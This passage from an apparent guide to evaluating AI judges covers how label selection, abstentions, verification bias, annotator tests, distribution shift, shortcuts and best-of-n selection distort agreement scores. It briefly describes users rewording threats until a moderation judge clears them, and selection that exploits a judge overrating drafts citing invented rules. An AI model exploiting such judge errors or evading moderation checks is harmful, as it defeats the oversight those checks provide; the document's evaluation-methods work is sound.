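People often disagree about acts in the middle of a moral scale, which leaves no single human verdict to compare an AI judge with. Researchers may drop these cases or settle them by majority vote, and sometimes they lose cases unintentionally through the way they collect labels. Each of these changes the judge's score and can also change how well people agree with one another, which is the usual yardstick for that score.

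### Keeping only cases with consensus

Suppose five moderators label 100 forum posts as harmful or not. They are unanimous on 80 posts and split three to two on the other 20. The AI judge matches their majority on 76 of the unanimous posts and 11 of the split ones, so its raw agreement is 87/100 = 0.87. Dropping the 20 split posts raises it to 76/80 = 0.95. If the judge and the majority each call half the posts harmful in both samples, kappa rises from 0.74 to 0.90, which moves it from "substantial" to "almost perfect".

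The motive for such a filter is usually reasonable. A three-to-two vote is weak evidence that a post is harmful, and it seems harsh to mark the judge wrong for siding with two moderators out of five. But the forum can't apply the filter to new posts, because it would need the moderators' verdicts, which the AI judge is supposed to replace. The 0.95 therefore applies only to posts that nobody can identify in advance.

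The filter helps more when the judge struggles with the same posts as people. In this example it does, matching the majority on 95% of unanimous posts and 55% of split ones. If it had matched 95% of both, the filter would not have changed the measured agreement. Cong and colleagues found almost no relationship between how hard summaries are for people to rate and how hard they are for small models, so on some tasks a consensus filter may remove few of the judge's errors.

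### Treating the majority vote as the truth

A majority vote keeps every post in the sample, but it counts a three-to-two split as heavily as a unanimous verdict. The result of a close vote also depends partly on which moderators happen to be on the panel. If 60% of all possible moderators would call a post harmful, a random panel of five would still vote "harmless" 32% of the time. When such a panel splits three to two, the majority says "harmless" 40% of the time.

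If the forum's 20 split posts are all this close, a judge that always gave the more popular verdict would match the panel on only about 12 of them. Even if it made no mistakes on the unanimous posts, its expected score on the full sample would be 0.92. The forum's judge matched 11 of the 20, a low score that may still be close to the best possible.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores against a majority vote have an unknown ceiling, since individual people don't always match the majority either. Without knowing how often they do, a reader can't tell whether a score of 0.87 is good.

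### Three ways to count abstentions

Rao and Callison-Burch note that when an AI judge answers "can't tell", it usually lacks information, whereas a human moderator who gives that answer tends to find the criterion ambiguous for that case. The counts below come from Rao and Callison-Burch's worked example, with the labels changed to fit the forum.

| | AI judge: harmful | AI judge: harmless | AI judge: can't tell |
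|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators: harmful | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Moderators: harmless | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Moderators: can't tell | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Researchers commonly handle these abstentions in one of three ways, and each answers a different question:

| Treatment of "can't tell" | Posts counted | Raw agreement | Kappa | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the post if either side abstains | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 | How often do they agree when both give a verdict? |
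| Count it as "harmless" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 | How often do they lead to the same action, if the forum leaves unclear posts up? |
| Keep it as a third verdict | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 | How often do they give the same one of three answers? |

A cautious forum might instead hide unclear posts, and so count "can't tell" as "harmful". Raw agreement is still 0.70, but kappa is 0.34.

Dropping abstentions gives an unbiased estimate for all 100 posts only if abstaining has nothing to do with how likely the two sides are to agree. That is rarely plausible, since people and models tend to abstain on hard cases. As with the dropped ties in MT-Bench, a judge can raise its score by avoiding the posts it would get wrong. (Letting it pass those posts to a person in use may still be sensible, but that is a different matter.)

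Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing any score that leaves out abstentions alongside the share of cases that remain, which is 70% here. They point out that a kappa of 0.7 from a sample with 40% abstentions isn't comparable to the same kappa from a sample with 5%.

### Labelling only the cases a filter has flagged

Harmful posts are rare, so a forum may save money by asking moderators to label only the posts that an automatic filter flags. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. Suppose patients who test positive for a cancer get a biopsy, most who test negative do not, and a study counts only the patients who had one. The study then leaves out most of the cancers that the test missed, so sensitivity looks too high. It also leaves out most of the healthy patients whom the test correctly cleared, so specificity looks too low.

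The same thing happens on the forum. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are harmful, and the filter has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. It flags 80 harmful posts and 90 harmless ones. Moderators label all 170 flagged posts, plus a random tenth of the 830 unflagged ones, which gives them about 2 more harmful posts and 81 more harmless ones. If the forum simply pools these labels, it gets:

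- sensitivity = 80 / (80 + 2) = 0.98, instead of 0.80
- specificity = 81 / (81 + 90) = 0.47, instead of 0.90

Without labels for unflagged posts, the forum can still calculate what share of flags are correct (80/170, or 47%), but it can't tell what the filter missed.

Flagged posts are also an unrepresentative sample for testing a different judge, because the filter misclassified every harmless post among them. Suppose an AI judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as the filter across all 1,000 posts, and half of its 90 false flags fall on posts the filter also wrongly flagged. Among the flagged posts, its specificity is 45/90 = 0.50. A researcher who saw only those posts would think the judge did no better than chance on harmless content, although it clears 90% of harmless posts overall.

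In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026), people labelled 6,642 chatbot outputs that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and considered only about 22% of them harmful. The paper reports near-chance accuracy for four other safety judges, but that is their accuracy on 2,746 of these flagged outputs, balanced so that half were harmful, not on all outputs.

### Human agreement on the same cases

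Agreement among people is a fair yardstick for an AI judge's score only if both figures come from the same cases. The consensus filter shows why:

| | All 100 posts | The 80 unanimous posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge and the majority vote | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| AI judge and a randomly chosen moderator | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Two randomly chosen moderators | 0.88 | 1.00 |

On all posts, the judge agrees with a moderator almost as often as another moderator would, trailing by two points. On the unanimous posts, the judge's score rises to 0.95, but it trails the moderators by five points. A developer who compared that 0.95 with the moderators' 0.88 on all posts would conclude that the judge is better than a person, but the judge scores below the moderators on both sets of posts.

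Selecting only contested posts distorts the human baseline even more. When five moderators split three to two, only four of their ten possible pairs agree, so human-human agreement on these posts is 40%. The AI judge agrees with a randomly chosen moderator on 51% of them, which seems to beat the humans by 11 points, but a coin flip would score 50%. The moderators look worse than chance only because the researcher picked the posts on which they disagreed.

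The AI judge and the human judges should also be compared with the same reference. Suppose every moderator is right on 80% of posts, with independent errors. Two moderators then agree on 68% of posts. The majority vote of three moderators is right about 90% of the time, and an AI judge as accurate as one moderator matches it on 74% of posts. Comparing the 74% with the 68% would make the AI judge look better than a moderator. Even an AI judge that was right only 75% of the time would look better, because it would match the majority vote on 70% of posts.

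This affects some published comparisons. The psychosis study, for instance, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the consensus of two people but compared those people only with each other, which probably makes the model look slightly better than it is.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the human yardstick into a pass-or-fail procedure. It needs at least three people who label the same cases, and usually 50 to 100 cases. For yes/no verdicts, it works like this:

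1. Set one moderator aside; call her Ana. For each post, find the share of the other moderators who agree with the AI judge and the share who agree with Ana.
2. Give a point to whichever of the two has the larger share. If the shares are equal, both get a point. Divide each total by the number of posts.
3. Test whether the judge's result is significantly higher than Ana's result minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
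4. Repeat this for every moderator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the moderators.

Suppose the judge and Ana tie on 80 of 100 posts, the judge does better on 7 and Ana does better on 13. The judge's result is 0.87 and Ana's is 0.93, a difference of 0.06. The standard error of that difference is about 0.045. With an allowance of 0.2, the test statistic is:

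t = (0.06 − 0.20) / 0.045 = −3.1

This is clearly significant, so the judge wins, even though Ana did better almost twice as often. With an allowance of 0.1, t is −0.9 and the judge doesn't win. Passing the test therefore means the judge is not much worse than a person, where ε sets how much worse it can be.

Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more money. This gives the judge the most leeway when it replaces the most qualified people. The choice of allowance can decide the result. In the first version of the paper, they tried a range of allowances on four models. Nearly all the models passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

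Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were tested on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results also varied within datasets. When rating photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with questions about shape.

The test also depends on which cases are in the sample. If the people disagree a lot, step 2 becomes noisy and the judge is unlikely to pass. If a consensus filter has removed every case they disagree on, the judge can only tie with Ana or lose to her, because she always matches the others.

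Skewed labels cause more trouble. In SummEval, a dataset of rated news summaries, people gave 89% of the ratings for factual consistency the top mark. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly top marks. It passed on consistency with a result of 0.87 in step 2, while the other models got about 0.45. Yet across SummEval as a whole, the correlation between its ratings and people's was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues think the test has picked up a real similarity to human ratings that correlation misses. But if 1% of posts were harmful, the forum judge that always says "harmless" would also pass easily, because it would lose to a careful moderator on only about one post in 100. The researchers offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, and a forum looking for rare threats should use it.

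### A test for changing groups of annotators

On many platforms, different people label different cases, so researchers cannot set one person aside and compare the rest. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for this situation. It draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the AI judge's, and checks how much agreement within the group falls. It repeats this on many random resamples of the cases. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters and for graded scores.

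The judge passes if the fall in alpha is reliably smaller than a tenth of the human disagreement, 1 − alpha. If human alpha is 0.60, alpha must stay above 0.56. The allowed fall grows as people disagree more, so a sample full of contested cases can make the test too easy. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when human alpha is under 0.2.

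The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, in 201 pairings of a model with a dataset. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 pairings, or 35%. When each model used whichever prompting method suited it best, the figure rose to 95, or 47%. This higher figure is a little generous because it gives most models four or five chances to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

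One dataset, of small photographs, had true labels available. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of them passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but only for a task that has right answers and on which people were 94% accurate.

Where people hold two views, the test favours the more common one. In another simulation, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group when both views matter.

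### The group comparison in Judge's Verdict

Han and colleagues used another human yardstick for the second test in *Judge's Verdict*, which 27 of 54 models passed. They calculated kappa for each pair of their three annotators, with an average of 0.801. They then averaged each model's kappa with the three annotators and expressed it as a z-score:

z = (model's kappa − average human-human kappa) / standard deviation of the human-human kappas

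Han and colleagues called the 23 models with a z between −1 and 1 "human-like" and the four with a z above 1 "super-consistent". The super-consistent models agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. Han and colleagues left open whether this reflects greater reliability or oversimplified judgment.

A model can be super-consistent by siding with the majority. If two annotators call an answer right and the third calls it wrong, only one of the three human pairs agrees, while a model that calls it right agrees with two of the three annotators.

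Despite the 1,994 answers, the standard deviation in the z-score comes from only three numbers, because three annotators form three pairs. The more the kappas of those pairs vary around a given average, the easier it is for a model to count as human-like. If they were 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a model would need a kappa of about 0.792. If they were 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, which have the same average, it would need only 0.759.

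The published z-scores also don't fit an average human kappa of 0.801. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, slightly below that average, so its z-score should be negative, but it is +0.61. Han and colleagues say that the human average varies with the model in the group, and judging by the z-scores, it was usually near 0.78. Only five of the 20 highest-ranked models have a kappa of 0.801 or more. Most of the "human-like" models therefore agree with people slightly less than people agree with one another, though that may be adequate for checking answers against a reference.

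### Three contested answers in the Thai bar exam

A few contested cases can make AI judges look far more consistent than experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers to a mock Thai bar exam on a scale from 0 to 10. All had the question, a reference answer and the official grading rules. The main comparison was between the examiners and a panel of three models: Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

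| | Alpha among three examiners | Alpha among three models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 answers | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Without the three contested answers | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Leaving out three answers shrinks the gap from 0.41 to 0.06. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the matter. The grading rules don't specify how serious this omission is. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

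Agreement among the examiners naturally rises without the answers that divided them most. On the other 12 answers, the examiners were nearly as consistent as the models, so the gap came mostly from the contested answers. A general claim that AI grades law essays more consistently than experts would therefore be misleading.

None of the 26 models graded the contested answers as the strict examiner did. The researchers classified 22 as in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, three as in between, and one, GPT-5.4 Nano, as close to the strict examiner's range. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that AI judges converge on the majority reading. They add that choosing a judge by its agreement with a human panel makes this convergence more likely, because a judge that shared the minority's view would score worse.

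The evidence is less clear for the three main models. They averaged 5.9 on the contested answers, while the two lenient examiners averaged 6.9 and all three examiners together averaged 5.1. The models' scores could therefore reflect a compromise between the examiners' readings as easily as the lenient reading.

The "majority" here is also only two examiners against one. If two more examiners had joined the panel and sided with the strict one, the models would have been in the minority with the same grades. The sample is small in other ways too. The 15 answers came from five candidates and three questions, and all three contested answers were to the same question. The 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The study can't show how often grading rules leave such gaps, but it shows how much three answers can affect a comparison when they do.

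### Cases with more than one defensible rating

The examiners disagreed with one another, but a single person can also find two ratings defensible. A moderator may consider a sarcastic post harmful on one reading of the rules and harmless on another. A form that allows only one answer hides this. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing a choice can lead developers to pick the wrong AI judge.

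Suppose the forum asks many moderators about one post and runs two AI judges on it many times. The first three columns show which answers the moderators and AI judges rate as defensible, and the last shows the answer they give when allowed only one.

| | Only "harmful" | Only "harmless" | Either | Forced to choose: "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| Judge A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
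| Judge B | 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% |

Judge A matches the moderators exactly on which answers to the post are defensible. But moderators who accept either answer pick "harmful" half the time, while Judge A always picks "harmless" when it accepts either. Judge B never treats both answers as defensible, yet its forced choices match the moderators' perfectly, so a test based on forced choices would rank it above Judge A.

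This matters when the forum acts on the verdicts. Suppose it removes a post if at least 60% of moderators consider "harmful" a defensible answer. For this post 70% do, so the forum should remove it. Judge A also gives 70%, but Judge B gives 55%, so a forum relying on Judge B would leave the post up. More forced-choice labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because many patterns of opinion produce the same 55%.

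Guerdan and colleagues prefer to add an option such as "maybe", with a clear instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, they suggest asking raters to tick every answer that could apply. For each answer, the researcher squares the difference between the share of people who ticked it and the share of runs in which the judge ticked it, then adds up the results. In the example, this error is 0 for Judge A and 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045 for Judge B. A developer who already has forced-choice labels can collect both forced-choice and tick-all labels for about 100 cases and use them to estimate the tick-all labels for the rest.

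The researchers compared these methods on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On potentially toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the comparison allowed for several defensible answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude was 30% worse at matching people's allow-or-remove decisions.

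Those rankings depend on an assumption, because the researchers had only forced-choice labels from people. They asked the models both for a single label and for every acceptable label, and used the answers to set a plausible range for how often a person who chose the negative label, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They then simulated people's full sets of answers across that range. The 30% figure is therefore an estimate of how large the problem could be. Nobody has yet measured how large it is with real moderators.

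The size of the benefit depends on the same unknown rate. The best forced-choice measure compared the full spread of people's answers with the judge's, instead of comparing majority votes. It picked judges almost as good as the new method's until the assumed rate reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Some other forced-choice measures did badly even at a rate of zero. One picked a judge whose error in estimating the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points larger than the best judge's. The models themselves often accepted a second answer, so their forced choices were a poor guide to their ratings when they could tick both.

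## When new cases differ from the tested ones

Even if the forum labels a good sample of posts, keeps the contested ones and compares its AI judge fairly with its moderators, the agreement score can be wrong a year later because the posts, the rules or the users' behaviour may have changed. Researchers call any such difference between the tested sample and the target cases distribution shift. Depending on what has changed, a developer may be able to correct for it by reweighting, which means recalculating the old results for a new mix of cases.

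### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example on the forum | What may stay the same | Does reweighting help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base rate | A quarrel brings more harmful posts of the usual sort | Sensitivity and specificity | Yes |
| The kinds of case | The forum opens a satire board | Agreement within each kind of post | Yes, for kinds already in the sample |
| The human standard | A new rule bans mild insults | The judge's verdicts on old posts | No, but moderators can relabel old posts |
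| The cases, in response to the judge | Users reword threats until the judge clears them | Nothing reliable | Rarely |

If the quarrel only adds more harmful posts like the old ones, the forum can put the new base rate of harmful posts into the earlier formulas for raw agreement and kappa. The main risk is that the new harmful posts are easier or harder to recognise than the old ones (the spectrum effect).

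The forum's judge agreed with moderators on 90% of plain posts and 40% of ironic ones. With 40% of posts ironic, overall agreement was 0.70. If the satire board raises that share to 70%, the forum can estimate the new agreement without labelling more posts, as 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.55. But it has no agreement rate for screenshots, which the sample never contained. If screenshots come to make up 20% of all posts and the rest keep the old mix, overall agreement could be anywhere from 0.56, if the judge disagrees with moderators on every screenshot, to 0.76, if it agrees on every one.

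A judge can score well overall and still do badly on one kind of case. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested one judge on 485 cases from RewardBench 2, and it passed their overall checks. But under the stricter of two prompts, it chose the labelled answer in only 58 of the 154 cases (38%) about following precise instructions. Ties counted as failures, so this doesn't mean the judge did worse than guessing. Still, a developer whose cases were all of this kind would find much less agreement than the overall result had led them to expect.

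**The human standard.** In the original table of 100 posts, moderators and the judge both called 30 harmless. If 10 of those contain mild insults, which the new rule counts as harmful, agreement drops from 0.70 to 0.60 and kappa from 0.40 to 0.17, although neither the posts nor the judge's verdicts have changed. Reweighting can't fix this because the old labels are now wrong. The forum can reuse the posts, but its moderators have to label them again. If it also adds the rule to the judge's prompt, it has to rerun the judge too. A standard can also drift unannounced as new moderators replace old ones.

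Users may change how they write in response to the judge. When the forum removes a threat that the judge flagged, the user may reword it and try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the judge, 41% of users who try up to five times will succeed. Other users can then copy the wording that worked. If the old sample doesn't contain that wording, reweighting the sample can't correct for it. To measure agreement on the new posts, people have to label posts written after the judge went into service, including ones the judge cleared.

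These changes often occur together. A satire board, for example, has more irony, probably a different share of harmful posts, and users who enjoy testing the limits.

### Shortcuts in the tested sample

A judge can also do well on the tested sample for the wrong reason. A shortcut is a feature that goes with the human verdicts in the tested sample but not elsewhere. Suppose a judge flags every post that contains a swear word and clears everything else:

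| | Harmful posts with swearing | Harmless posts with swearing | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested sample | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.90 |
| Football board | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.40 |

On the football board, fans swear without meaning harm, and the real threats are polite. The base rate is 50% in both places, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity both fall from 0.90 to 0.40. The forum could have predicted this drop by sorting the tested posts by whether they contained swearing, because the judge got every polite threat and every harmless post with swearing wrong. But someone would have had to think of checking for swearing, and the sample contained only ten posts of these two kinds.

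Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured how well shortcuts predict the labels in public test sets. They trained simple models to pick the answer the labels favoured in each pair, using only surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters. The models reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% in RM-Bench. The paper's summary reports a range of 55% to 67% across five sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has no comparable figure because its answers are rated one at a time.

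Guessing would get 50%, so these results are less dramatic than they sound. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of untied MT-Bench comparisons in 2023, about twice as far above chance as the surface-only model. The results show that part of a judge's agreement on these sets could come from surface form, but we can't tell how much from the score. They don't show that AI judges use these shortcuts. Chen and colleagues point to the large audit by Norman and colleagues, which found a negligible bias towards longer answers in all 21 judges.

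RewardBench tried to remove the advantage of longer answers by limiting the length of the preferred ones, but this reversed the advantage, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. The preferred answers in RM-Bench were the hardest to guess from features such as length, probably because every pair is written in three styles, so that style varies within the test.

The surface patterns also transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues trained their models on one set and tested them on another in the only two of 20 combinations where the labels allowed it. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.16 and 0.11, so much of what the models had learned was specific to one set, as one would expect of a shortcut. MT-Bench is harder to interpret, since people may really prefer longer answers there.

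### Keeping and changing a verdict

A researcher can check whether a judge responds to substance by editing a case and seeing whether the verdict changes. A valid judge should change its verdict when the edit changes the correct verdict, and only then. The test needs both cosmetic and substantive edits, because a judge that never changes its verdict would pass with cosmetic edits alone, and one that always changes it would pass with substantive edits alone.

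Chen and colleagues ran this two-way test on seven models, which judged whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits were cosmetic, changing only the presentation, while others made the claim broader or more confident, for instance by deleting a "may". Three people labelled all 478 edits without knowing the intended effect of each. The researchers kept an edit only if the majority label matched its intended effect and the annotators were consistent enough about that type of edit. They then set each model's threshold so that the model kept its verdict on at least 90% of the cosmetic edits.

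| Edit | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| *Should not change the verdict* | |
| Different formatting | 3% |
| More or less formal wording | 5% |
| Different order of clauses | 8% |
| *Should change the verdict* | |
| Removing a hedge | 21% |
| Adding an intensifier | 24% |
| Widening the population | 30% |
| Removing a condition | 38% |
| Strengthening a quantifier | 45% |

On average, the seven judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts under cosmetic edits but changed only 31.9% under substantive ones. All seven changed their verdicts more often when an edit made a claim broader (38% on average) than when it made a claim more confident (26%). Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, changing 56% of its verdicts, while Llama 4 Scout changed 9%.

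The percentages depend on the threshold, and a looser one would have caught more changes of substance but also raised more false alarms. The seven judges were also small or inexpensive models, and the test covered a single question about scientific claims. Still, the pattern resembles the result for the reworded moral scenarios, where GPT-4o-mini's judgments barely changed after a word reversed the meaning. A forum could run the same check by adding or removing a "not" in a few dozen posts.

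### Newer models and new questions

When new chatbots come out every few months, the answers that a developer's AI judge has to grade change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by training judges on answers from older, weaker models and testing them on answers from newer, stronger ones.

The researchers used olympiad-style maths problems and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, which cover 14 fields. Nine models answered each question 20 times. On the maths problems, the weaker group of models got 17% to 26% of answers right and the stronger group 42% to 50%. Each test case paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the judge couldn't rely on recognising the better model's style. The researchers trained three open-weight models as judges, using three training methods. As in JudgeBench, a judge was marked correct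 only if it chose the right answer with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

The results for the largest judge, Mistral 24B, with the method that combined two kinds of training, show the general pattern. These are scores on maths questions it had not seen:

| Version of the judge | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
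| Trained on older models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained on newer models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, losing 0.9 to 6.2 points in maths and 0.1 to 1.8 points on MMLU-Pro. Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges generalise poorly to newer answers. But in their tests, models with no judge training also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the newer maths answers. Averaged over all the maths results, trained judges lost 3.6 points and untrained ones 3.5. Most of the drop may therefore come from the newer answers being harder to judge, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing.

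The retraining results are better evidence that the training data matter. On the newer maths answers, judges trained on such answers beat those trained on older ones by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the older answers, they ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better. On MMLU-Pro, they almost always matched or beat the older judges on old answers. So a developer who retrains a judge on newer answers can usually keep using it to grade older chatbots.

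New questions caused larger losses than new models. Singh and colleagues tested judges on fresh answers to questions from the training data and on questions the judges had never seen. In maths, 17 of 18 trained judges did worse on the unseen questions, and the best judge fell from 81.3% to 71.1%. Untrained models scored about the same on both sets, with differences of at most 1.7 points, so the unseen questions weren't much harder. The trained judges had probably learned something about particular problems, such as their answers, and a test that reused training questions would not have revealed this shortcut.

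The base rate can't explain any of these changes, because every case contains one right and one wrong answer. The standard also stayed the same, because it came from an answer key. The study therefore isolates the effect of new kinds of case unusually well, but it doesn't measure agreement with human opinion, and all three judges are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

### Altered medical concepts

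*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports a much larger drop, in which Claude Opus 4.6's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on unaltered medical concepts but only 0.24 on altered ones. The review credits the result to *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* by Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026). They built simulated patients to test an AI system that helps people choose an antidepressant, and used an AI judge to check the medical content of the conversations.

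The drop suggests that the judge recognises familiar facts but misses changed ones. The published version of the study reports milder results, with an F1-score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.93 overall and 0.77 on the altered concepts. It adds that the human annotators also disagreed with one another on those items.

The two accounts are compatible. In an invented example with 100 altered concepts, a person and the judge both say "yes" to 53, both say "no" to 15, and each says "yes" to 16 that the other says "no" to. F1 is then 0.77 and kappa is 0.25. F1 can be fairly high while kappa is low because F1 ignores the cases both say "no" to.

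The disagreement among annotators matters more, because the judge's 0.24 should be compared with how well humans agreed with each other on the same items. The fall from 0.78 to 0.24 is a good reason to test altered cases separately, but it doesn't measure how much worse the judge itself became. Shawon and colleagues recommend using the judge for large-scale screening and keeping human review for edge cases.

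### Picking the highest-scored answer

Developers use AI judges to choose responses as well as to grade them. Suppose the forum's chatbot writes several drafts of each reply, and the forum sends the one that the AI judge scores highest. Engineers call this best-of-n, where n is the number of drafts. The judge is more likely to pick a draft that it overrates, so the winning drafts are not a random sample.

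Suppose people give a third of ordinary drafts 5 points out of 10, a third 7 and a third 9, and the AI judge gives each of these drafts the same score as people do. But one draft in 100 cites a forum rule that doesn't exist. People give these drafts 2 points, while the judge gives them 10 because of the citation. The judge still matches people on 99% of all drafts.

| Drafts per reply | Chance that the winner cites an invented rule | Judge's average score for the winner | People's average score for the winner |
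|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| 4 | 4% | 8.64 | 8.32 |
| 16 | 15% | 9.15 | 7.96 |
| 64 | 47% | 9.47 | 5.68 |
| 256 | 92% | 9.92 | 2.53 |

Choosing among four drafts improves the replies. The benefit starts to shrink at 16 drafts, and at 64 the forum would do better to send the first draft. The judge's scores keep rising throughout, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the replies were still improving. Testing the judge beforehand might not reveal the problem, because a random sample of 100 drafts has a 37% chance of containing no invented rule.

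Theoretical work confirms that a judge with low average error can still select badly when new cases differ from the tested ones. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the judge's average squared error stays within a fixed limit, but best-of-n picks the worst draft whenever one particular answer is missing from the drafts. Counting how often the judge ranks two answers wrongly doesn't solve the problem. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a judge can have a low rate of such errors and a large squared error, or a high rate and a small squared error. It also proves that the rate isn't enough to bound the loss from selection across all problems, even when combined with a measure of how far two distributions of answers differ.

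These are worst cases, and several things limit the damage:

- Selection can only pick what the chatbot writes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that finding a rare overrated answer depends on how common it is and how many drafts there are. With four drafts, a flaw in one draft per million hardly matters.
- The direction of the errors matters. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses a judge that only approves or rejects. If it wrongly rejects some good drafts but never approves a bad one, writing more drafts makes up for the error. Wrong approvals set a ceiling. When 20% of drafts are good and the judge approves 90% of the good and 10% of the bad, 69% of approved drafts are good, however many the chatbot writes.
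- The fault lies in the judge's errors and not in selection itself. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n.

A developer can also select answers more cautiously. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a suitably pessimistic way of scoring answers beats ordinary best-of-n.

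### Good correlation and poor choices

Choosing answers by a judge's scores can work poorly even when no answer is wildly overrated. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the answer it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. This method picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

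The correlation was misleading because it mostly reflected differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every chatbot and others get poor ones, so a judge that can tell these prompts apart will correlate with the reference scores. But the forum's chatbot has to answer the prompt it gets, so selection depends on whether the judge can rank the answers to a single prompt. The correlation for that task was 0.27.

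Landesberg's figures make it possible to split the overall correlation. Differences among answers to the same prompt account for 26% of the variance in the judge's scores and 19% of the variance in the reference scores. Their contribution is therefore:

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

The other 0.41 of the 0.47 comes from agreement about which prompts have better answers overall.

Ties made the choices worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. Landesberg also added one deliberately bad answer per prompt, as a careless test designer might. The overall correlation jumped to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the four serious answers.

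GPT-5 achieved 61% of the possible improvement on 7,000 pairs when it compared answers directly, up from 21% when it scored them one at a time. However, those pairs included 500 easy ones, and in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring. Better judges also reduced the problem. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.23 and achieved 19%.

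The main weakness of the study is its reference scores. Landesberg took them from an earlier dataset instead of collecting new human votes, so the scores may favour judges that resemble whatever produced them. Most of the four answers also came from different chatbots or prompts, whereas a forum would usually choose among drafts from one chatbot. A pilot with drafts from a single chatbot gave an even worse result, 2% of the possible improvement despite an overall correlation of 0.70, but it had only 24 prompts.

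Landesberg notes that the overall correlation can still be the right measure for comparing whole chatbots across many prompts, where nobody has to choose between two answers to the same prompt.

### Judges that hold up across kinds of case

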